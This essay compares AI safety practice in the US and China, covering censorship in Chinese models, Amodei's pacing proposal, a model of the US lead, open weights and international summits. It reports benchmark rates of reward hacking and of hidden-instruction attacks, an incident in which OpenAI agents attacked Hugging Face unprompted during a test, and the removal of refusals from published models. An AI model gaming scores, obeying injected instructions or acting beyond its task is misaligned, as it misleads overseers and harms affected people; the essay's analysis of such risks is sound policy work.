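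Nationality explains only part of the difference between models. In December 2026, the safety start-up Gray Swan launched a tracker that covers 17 benchmarks. One of them measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Z.ai's and Moonshot's models were among the worst, but so were open-weight models from Nvidia. Two closed American models, xAI's Grok 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, also did badly, with reward-hacking rates of 50.9% and 62.8%. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, had a rate of 0.8%.

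Gray Swan tested models by hiding malicious instructions in the content they read. Attacks succeeded 94.3% of the time against the most vulnerable model, an American open-weight model from Nvidia, and 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Someone who compared only Chinese open-weight models with closed American ones could easily mistake the effect of publishing weights for an effect of Chinese practice.

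### Information control inside the models

Wang argues that the rules that make Chinese AI look well regulated also make it an instrument of censorship. To obey the 2023 regulation, developers must keep politically sensitive material out of their training data and filter their models' output. Other laws punish speech that the Communist Party considers a threat to its rule. As a result, leading Chinese models refuse to answer, evade the question or repeat the official view when users ask about Tiananmen, Xinjiang, Taiwan or Xi Jinping. In CAISI's 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate party narratives four times as often as the American models, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*.

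The regulation also gives the state power over users. A provider that discovers someone using its service for illegal activities must act against that person, keep the records and report to the authorities. Chinese law treats some peaceful political speech as a crime, so these duties can apply to dissidents as well as fraudsters. The regulation limits what companies may do with people's conversations, but it protects users much less from the government. Wang also cites an Australian report that China is using models in minority languages to tighten its surveillance of ethnic minorities.

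Some of this control remains when the models are used abroad, because it is built into their weights. Wang describes companies outside China that tried to remove the pro-party bias from a DeepSeek model, sometimes without success, and others that didn't try. Three European assessments found that the distortions extend beyond Chinese politics to topics such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

The most worrying example is a local-language chatbot that Ugandan developers built on Alibaba's Qwen-3. The China Media Project found that it repeated Beijing's preferred account of China and softened criticism of Uganda's own government. No Chinese rule requires models to soften criticism of other governments. Qwen-3 may have learnt to do this for governments in general, or the Ugandan developers may have added material that had this effect. Researchers could find out by asking the original Qwen-3 the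 same questions. If it softens criticism just as much, a government could get a chatbot that is less critical of it without having to order one.

The extent of the censorship also depends on the language. According to CAISI's summary, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was about as heavily censored in Chinese as the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested, but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. An English-speaking programmer may therefore never notice the censorship, while a Chinese-speaking reader in Malaysia or Canada gets much the same answers as one in Beijing. Tests in English alone would miss the heavier censorship that Chinese speakers encounter.

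A country could score well on a count of its AI laws and on tests for biological weapons risk even if its citizens couldn't ask a chatbot about their own history. People who compare safety practice therefore need to record access to information separately, or they will give China credit for its censorship.

### What a survey of Western laboratories misses

The nine companies in the AI Safety Index have an average score of 1.27. The average rises to 1.54 without the three Chinese companies, to 1.53 without Meta, xAI and Mistral, and to 2.32 when only the three best-known Western laboratories are counted. Leaving out China therefore makes the industry look safer than it is, but leaving out the lower-scoring Western companies has almost the same effect.

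Western surveys also tend to cover what Western laboratories produce, such as published frameworks and voluntary pledges. In China, officials can demand an assessment before launch and order a service to stop. A survey that omits these powers would present the industry as self-regulating, which is wrong for much of what Chinese companies offer the public. It would also leave out the open-weight models that people in the West already run on their own computers, where neither Chinese officials nor the developer can enforce safeguards.

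Much of Chinese practice is hidden from outsiders. Officials who inspect AI services have to keep commercial and state secrets confidential, so foreigners can't learn from the regulation whether security assessments ever test for hacking or biology capabilities. They also can't see what a developer's staff do with a model before its release, or whether an engineer who objected would keep their job. Some of this is hidden in the United States too. The Future of Life Institute couldn't assess how well any of the nine companies protect their models' weights from theft.

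Open weights have so far made up for some of this secrecy, because CAISI could download GLM-5.2 and test it without Z.ai's help. Nobody outside Alibaba can download Qwen4-Max, so testers have to send their questions to Alibaba's service, where the company can see them and can change the model or its filters at any time.

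## Whether safety limits and agreements can work without China

Outsiders can test a Chinese model once its weights are public, but they have no say in how fast its developer builds the next one. This is a problem for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the development of frontier models so that safety work can keep up. An American law or a pact among American companies would slow only part of the industry.

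### Amodei's proposal

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says companies should keep training AI models but take enough time to make each one safe and to let outsiders confirm that they have. He gives two reasons. The first is that AI has been improving much faster since roughly the summer, because developers now use it to build its successors. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a test, without being asked to. Amodei fears that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

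His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give a team of independent evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, much as some banks have government supervisors working on their premises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need government help for some of this, since competitors can't freely agree to slow down product improvements. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic has committed to the first step whatever others do.

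*AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Amodei accepts that the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down alone. Any slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. To protect the lead, he asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to act against smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Two months later, the Commerce Department's rule on rented chips partly addressed remote access.

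Anthropic argues elsewhere that compute is the most important ingredient of a frontier model and that democracies mainly need to avoid wasting their advantage in it. The company would gain commercially from controls that hold back its Chinese competitors, which is a reason to check the argument, and the arithmetic of a lead is simple.

### Replies from Beijing and from critics

Chinese officials responded to the part about chips. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions to contain China. As KPBS reports them, neither reply addressed whether Chinese companies should slow down too.

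Beijing's complaint still matters to the plan because Amodei himself writes that pacing the whole world "will require cooperation with China". His third step therefore needs the consent of a government that his second step tries to keep behind. Falcucci, in *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to a Singapore newspaper, argues that it is unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after being called a "grave danger". He would start from what both sides stand to lose, as American and Soviet negotiators did in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. But those negotiators reached agreements while each side kept building up its defences and speaking harshly of the other, so hostile language makes agreement harder but does not rule it out.

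In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Amodei doesn't explain, for instance, how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination, or how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming one. Bauschard also sees a contradiction in fearing that AI will escape human control while assuming that America would control the AI it used to win.

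Others think the plan concedes too much to China. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with Donald Trump, who called the demands for a slowdown part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China get ahead. Bauschard and Leavy disagree about how much a lead is worth, which is a separate question from how long it would last during a slowdown.

### A simple model of the lead

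The following model is only an illustration. Suppose that American and Chinese developers normally advance at the same speed, one month of progress per month, and that the Americans are L months ahead. The Americans slow down by a fraction f. Chinese developers share a fraction c of that slowdown, perhaps because they have less to copy. American developers now make 1 − f months of progress each month and Chinese ones make 1 − cf, so the lead shrinks by f(1 − c) every month. It lasts

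L / (f(1 − c)) months.

Epoch AI measured an average American lead of about seven months. If American developers halve their pace, a seven-month lead lasts 14 months when Chinese developers keep their current pace (c = 0) and 28 months when they slow down half as much as the Americans (c = 0.5).

The leader cares more about how much extra time it gains before dangerous capabilities arrive. When the lead runs out, the frontier is L / (1 − c) months behind where it would otherwise have been, regardless of f. If American companies have a seven-month lead and their rivals don't slow down, they gain seven months whether they halve their speed for 14 months or stop completely for seven. A country can therefore slow down only by as much as it leads, unless its rivals slow down too.

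| Share of the slowdown that Chinese developers follow (c) | How long a 7-month lead lasts at half speed | Total delay at the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (they speed up) | 9.3 months | 4.7 months |
| 0 | 14 months | 7 months |
| 0.25 | 18.7 months | 9.3 months |
| 0.5 | 28 months | 14 months |
| 0.75 | 56 months | 28 months |
| 1 | No limit | No limit |

An analysis that omits China implies that American companies could slow down for as long as they liked, because it includes no one who could catch up. It gives the same answer as assuming that Chinese developers would match every American slowdown exactly. An analysis that treats China as wholly independent assumes that they wouldn't slow down at all in response (c = 0), and may underestimate the time available.

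Amodei thinks that "an extra year or two" would greatly reduce the risk. A seven-month lead can provide one year only if c is at least 0.42, and two years only if it is at least 0.71. Trump said in September that America was ahead "by at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. With a lead that long, America would need less help from Chinese developers to gain the extra time, but Trump concluded that the country would not be "putting on brakes". Most measurements put China's lag at much less than a year.

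In practice the leader would want to stop before its lead reached zero. If it kept three of its seven months, it could gain only four months with c = 0 and eight with c = 0.5.

### How far Chinese developers would slow down too

Nobody has measured c. It is probably above zero, since Chinese developers distil American models and copy ideas such as reasoning models, and a slower leader would give them less to learn from. ChinaTalk estimates that their lag would roughly double if they couldn't follow so closely, which is consistent with this, but a forecaster would need further assumptions to convert that lag into a speed.

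*America First*, a newsletter article, argues that slowing AI development at American companies would probably slow progress on open models elsewhere too. The argument, which the author calls speculation, draws on researcher Gavin Leech's rough estimate of how much different factors contribute to progress at developers like Moonshot. The article also points out that companies could delay releasing new capabilities without slowing their internal work nearly as much. This would deny Chinese developers new models to distil while leaving the American companies' real lead intact. But it would do little to prevent the accidents Amodei fears, because they can happen during testing, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

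The value of c could also change during a slowdown. A company that relies on copying runs out of things to copy as it catches up, so c might rise towards the end, although a company with good ideas of its own would keep making progress.

It could even be negative. If Beijing saw an American slowdown as a chance to take the lead, it might pool the country's compute, which it has not done so far. Investors and researchers might also move to companies that had not slowed down. In the table, the lead shrinks to about nine months if the follower speeds up by half as much as the leader slows down.

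Export controls can slow Chinese developers regardless of what American companies do. If controls held Chinese developers to 80% of their normal speed while American companies worked at half speed, a seven-month American lead would last about 23 months, compared with 14 months without controls. This is why Amodei combines pacing with chip controls. The drawback is that Beijing sees the controls as proof that the safety argument is a pretext.

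The assumption that American and Chinese developers normally progress at the same speed may be wrong too. If AI speeds up research most at the companies with the best models, American developers are pulling ahead, and slowing down would also give up part of that growing advantage.

Most proposed safety rules would slow companies far less than the 50% in the example. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete rules safety advocates ask for would set the United States back perhaps 1% or 2% in the race, while it has about ten times as much compute as China. If that means 2% slower progress, a seven-month lead would last 350 months, or 29 years, even with c = 0. The estimate is rough, but even if it is five times too low, the lead would last almost six years. People who reject required testing because of China are therefore using an argument that applies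 only to large slowdowns. Those who want to stop AI development mostly ask for all countries to stop together. The campaign group Pause AI, for example, wants a treaty with enforcement that China would have to sign.

### Why published weights cross borders

People can copy a model's published weights to another country and run them without the developer's help. A government can order websites in its territory to remove the weights and cloud companies to stop running the model, but it can't find every copy on a private disk. The developer can't fix a fault in those copies either, though it can fix one in a service it runs itself.

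American safeguards therefore protect people only from attackers who have to use American services. If Claude refuses to write an attack on a hospital's network, an attacker can take a published model that is some months behind in ability and remove its refusals. Chinese safeguards have the same limit, because people in China can adapt published American models, as PLA researchers did with Meta's Llama. If China required companies to test models for hacking ability before publishing their weights, the rule would protect American hospitals as much as Chinese ones.

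Published weights also change what pacing achieves. If American developers at full speed would reach a dangerous level of ability in 12 months, Chinese developers, seven months behind, would reach it in 19 months and might publish the weights. Defenders would by then have had seven months to prepare with the help of the American model.

If American companies work at half speed and Chinese ones don't slow down, the Americans reach the dangerous capability in 24 months and the Chinese in 19. The danger arrives seven months later than it would have, but in a model that anyone can download, so defenders get no head start. If Chinese developers share half of the slowdown, the Americans get there in 24 months and the Chinese in a little over 25. The danger then arrives a year later than it would have, but the defenders' head start shrinks from seven months to about one. Researchers have more time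 to make the models safe, while defenders, such as the people who repair hospital software, have less time with the best tools before anyone can download them. A government that wants both the extra research time and the longer head start has to bring Chinese developers further into the slowdown or persuade them to hold their weights back for longer.

Z.ai and Alibaba have recently held weights back without any treaty, but neither has to do so with its next model.

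### What one country can do alone

Whether a safety measure needs China's participation depends on where the danger comes from. A country can do a lot to prevent accidents in its own laboratories, but it has little control over how people use a foreign model.

| Measure | What a country gains by acting alone | What depends on others |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting unreleased models from theft | Rivals and criminals can't copy its best models | What they build themselves |
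| Testing models before staff use them widely | Fewer accidents in its own companies | Accidents abroad that spread over the internet |
| Embedded evaluators | Its own companies can't easily hide incidents | Whether foreign companies allow them |
| Repairing software flaws | Hospitals and power grids resist attacks by any model | How soon attackers get strong models |
| Filters on AI services | Less help for attackers from its closed models | Whether published models give the same help |
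| Slowing the frontier | A delay of about the length of its lead | Any delay beyond that |

The first four measures are worthwhile even if no other country copies them. Better protection against theft also makes the lead last longer, because a thief who steals an unreleased model closes the gap at once. Only the measure in the last row raises the problem people usually mean when they ask what China would do.

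### China at the international summits

Governments have held a series of AI summits since November 2023, and China's part in them has varied. At the first, at Bletchley Park in Britain, China joined the United States, the EU and more than two dozen other countries in signing a declaration that acknowledged the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. A smaller group without China then agreed with several AI companies on government testing of new models.

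China took part in the ministers' meeting at the Seoul summit in May 2024 but did not sign its statement. Zhipu, now Z.ai, signed separate company commitments, which included publishing a safety framework by the next summit in early 2025. As of June 2026, it still hadn't published one. The network of national AI safety institutes, which governments launched in San Francisco in November 2024 to share testing methods, has never included China.

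The positions reversed at the Paris summit in February 2025, where China signed the joint statement. The United States declined to sign it, and China sent Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing as Xi Jinping's special envoy, according to NewsDrum's *China slams Vance’s ‘authoritarian regimes’ jibe on accessing AI*. By then the summits' subject had widened from catastrophic risks to access, jobs and energy. Both countries endorsed the declaration of the New Delhi summit in February 2026.

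| Forum | China | United States | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit, 2023 | Attended and signed | Attended and signed | No |
| Seoul summit, 2024 | Attended the ministers' meeting, did not sign | Signed | No |
| Network of safety institutes, 2024 | Not a member | Founding member | No |
| Paris summit, 2025 | Attended and signed | Attended, did not sign | No |
| UN scientific panel and dialogue, 2025 | Supported them | Later voted against the panel's members | No |
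| New Delhi summit, 2026 | Endorsed the declaration | Endorsed the declaration | No |
| G20 "Carolina Principles", 2026 | Endorsed them | Proposed them | No |

None of these texts obliges either country to do anything. An account of the summits that left out China would get the list of signatories wrong, but it wouldn't miss a legal limit on Chinese developers, because the texts set none. It could just as easily mislead readers by implying that the American signatures limit American companies.

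In August 2025, the UN General Assembly agreed to set up a panel of 40 scientists and an annual dialogue of governments. The panel assesses evidence but can't inspect a company or stop a training run. In February 2026, the United States was one of only two countries to vote against the panel's proposed members.

The most recent agreement discourages new controls on AI. Washington wanted G20 members not to create new oversight bodies for AI, according to *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026). All of the members, including China and Russia, endorsed the resulting principles in September, according to *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* (Eastland). Under the principles, governments should regulate AI sector by sector, avoid new regulatory bodies, work more closely with companies when vetting new technology, and weigh the downsides of delaying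 useful products.

G20 leaders are due to adopt the principles at their summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December, which Trump says Xi will attend, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). The outcome was therefore unknown in early December 2026. But the September endorsement already shows that agreement with China need not make rules stricter, since the two governments found it easier to agree on light regulation than on limits.

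### China's proposed organisation

China also wants its own organisation. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang announced a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with headquarters in Shanghai. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) compares the plan with 14 other international AI bodies and agreements, looking at who may join each and what it is for.

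They first scored each body's founding text 0, 0.5 or 1 for the weight it gives to each of a set of principles. They then placed each body between two poles by adding its scores for sovereignty, development and openness and subtracting its scores for rights and safety. They also rated how open each body's membership is, from 0 for a club to 1 for a body any state can join.

| Body or agreement | Orientation | Breadth of membership | Formal machinery (0 to 5) |
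|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO (proposed) | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| China's Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | +1.5 | 1.00 | 1 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | +1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| UN panel and dialogue | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| Bletchley summit | −1.0 | 0.60 | 2 |
| Network of safety institutes | −1.0 | 0.25 | 3 |
| EU AI Act | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |

Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO would be the first standing organisation to combine open membership, no test of members' political values, and a focus on development. The only other case with all three features is China's own 2023 initiative, which is a declaration. None of the eight Western or like-minded cases they studied focuses on development, while six of the other seven do. They read this as a second pole forming in the international politics of AI.

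Guey and colleagues' finding about emphasis is more secure than their finding about an empty corner. UNESCO's recommendation is as open and as concerned with development as China's initiative, and differs from it by only half a point of orientation, the smallest step a coder can take on a single principle. Another coder might well have put UNESCO in China's corner, and Guey and colleagues haven't yet checked whether two people would give the same scores. The study is a draft, and four of its five authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. They have published their full scores, so others can check them.

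The index also subtracts safety from development, which treats the two as a trade-off. A body that gave full weight to all five principles would score +1, the same as one that cared about development alone. So WAICO's +2.0 doesn't mean that its founders ignore safety. The action plan that China published with the proposal includes "safety and controllability" among its principles.

As of June 2026, WAICO had a name, a host city and a statement of purpose, but no specified budget, voting rules or secretariat. Guey and colleagues expect it to set no political conditions and to attract mainly developing countries that don't belong to the Western groups. They also expect it to share few members with the Global Partnership on AI, which states join by declaring shared democratic values.

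Someone who surveyed only the Western bodies would conclude that governments meet about AI mostly to discuss rights and safety, and would miss that many poorer countries want access to AI and the skills to use it. But leaving out WAICO doesn't currently change the analysis of limits on frontier models, because nothing in the published plan would slow developers or subject them to inspection.

### The US-China talks of 2026

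The US and Chinese governments, which matter most for pacing AI development, have started talking directly about AI. After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September, the White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). CBS News reported that China confirmed both in a one-page statement that gave few details.

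Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That exchange would be the most useful part for pacing, because a government can't judge whether the other side's companies are being careful without some shared idea of a proper test.

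Before the Shenzhen summit, experts told VOA what the channel would need. Paul Triolo, the consultant, said that both governments would first have to make their own large AI companies report serious incidents. They would then need to agree on a threshold for telling the other side and employ technical staff who could understand the reports. He suggested that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings thought the governments would concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during research from deliberate attacks, and said that anything involving the control of nuclear weapons should reach both leaders quickly.

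The attack on Hugging Face shows why company reporting comes first. According to OpenAI, the attack took place from 11 to 13 July, but the company didn't discover until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. If the target had been a Chinese power company, officials in Washington could have spent a week honestly denying any American involvement. A telephone line wouldn't have helped, because nobody at the American end would have known who was responsible. Amodei's embedded evaluators might have shortened that delay. They are another measure that one country can take alone, and they would make an agreement with China more useful.

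Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the US-China relationship can support. He says China is near enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would be satisfied with a conversation about how each country sees the risks.

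Trump went further after he met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November. He told reporters the next day that super intelligence "may be too super", so the two leaders would set up "joint guardrails". In September he had still said he would rather not "open it up" while America was ahead. But according to an NPR report published by WGCU, the administration gave no details of what the guardrails would be, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply in each country. Bessent separately described an understanding on human control of military AI that is no more specific.

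In the model, these talks could raise c only if they led Chinese companies to slow down when American ones did. An incident channel makes a crisis less likely to turn into a conflict, which is valuable however fast AI develops, but it doesn't lead companies to slow down together. The guardrails might affect the pace, but an analyst in December 2026 has no text to analyse. Giving them much weight in a forecast would repeat the mistake of treating AI Plus targets as results.

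### Keeping China out of some forums

Espionage is one good reason to hold some discussions without China. To test whether a model can hack a bank, experts have to draw out its best attacks, and notes on how they did so would be useful to an attacker. Safety research can also improve a model's general abilities. If American and British institutes shared everything with a Chinese partner, Chinese law could oblige that partner to help China's intelligence services and keep that help secret. Vice President JD Vance gave a broader warning in Paris, telling countries that an authoritarian partner "seeks to infiltrate, dig in and seize your information infrastructure".

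Protecting rights is another reason to make agreements without China. Chinese officials count political stability as part of AI safety, so a common standard for "safe" AI could end up approving censorship. A group of democracies can write freedom of expression into its rules without negotiating over it.

The third is delay. When every member must agree, any one of them can hold up the work, and a government whose companies are behind has some reason to do so while they catch up. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, wants democracies to cooperate on safety research and adopt common standards for transparency and incident reporting, as part of a wider effort to dominate the AI industry from raw materials to finished services. The democracies could begin next month with the partners who are ready.

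These arguments apply to particular subjects and don't justify keeping China out of every discussion. Two governments can agree on when to warn each other about a runaway agent without revealing how to build one. They can exchange lists of the dangers they test for and keep the test questions secret. A narrow agreement on accidents doesn't need to define acceptable speech. Large meetings do cause delays, but a small group can go ahead with joint testing while a larger one negotiates, much as happened at Bletchley.

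Verification would be the weakest part of an agreement with China. Amodei regards evaluators as the key to any promise to slow down because they would work inside a company and see its training runs. It is hard to imagine DeepSeek letting in an American evaluator, or Anthropic letting in an inspector from Beijing. Governments could instead check things that reveal less, such as how many chips a large data centre is using, but they would have to know where all the large data centres are. Some Chinese clusters are missing from every public list, and part of China's compute is in Malaysia.

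But excluding China also makes verification harder. Officials who never meet their Chinese counterparts have to infer China's intentions from translated plans and engineers' blogs. If a group of democracies agreed to slow down without China, they would have only about seven months, based on China's average lag, before they had to speed up again or ask Beijing for help with no lead left to bargain with.
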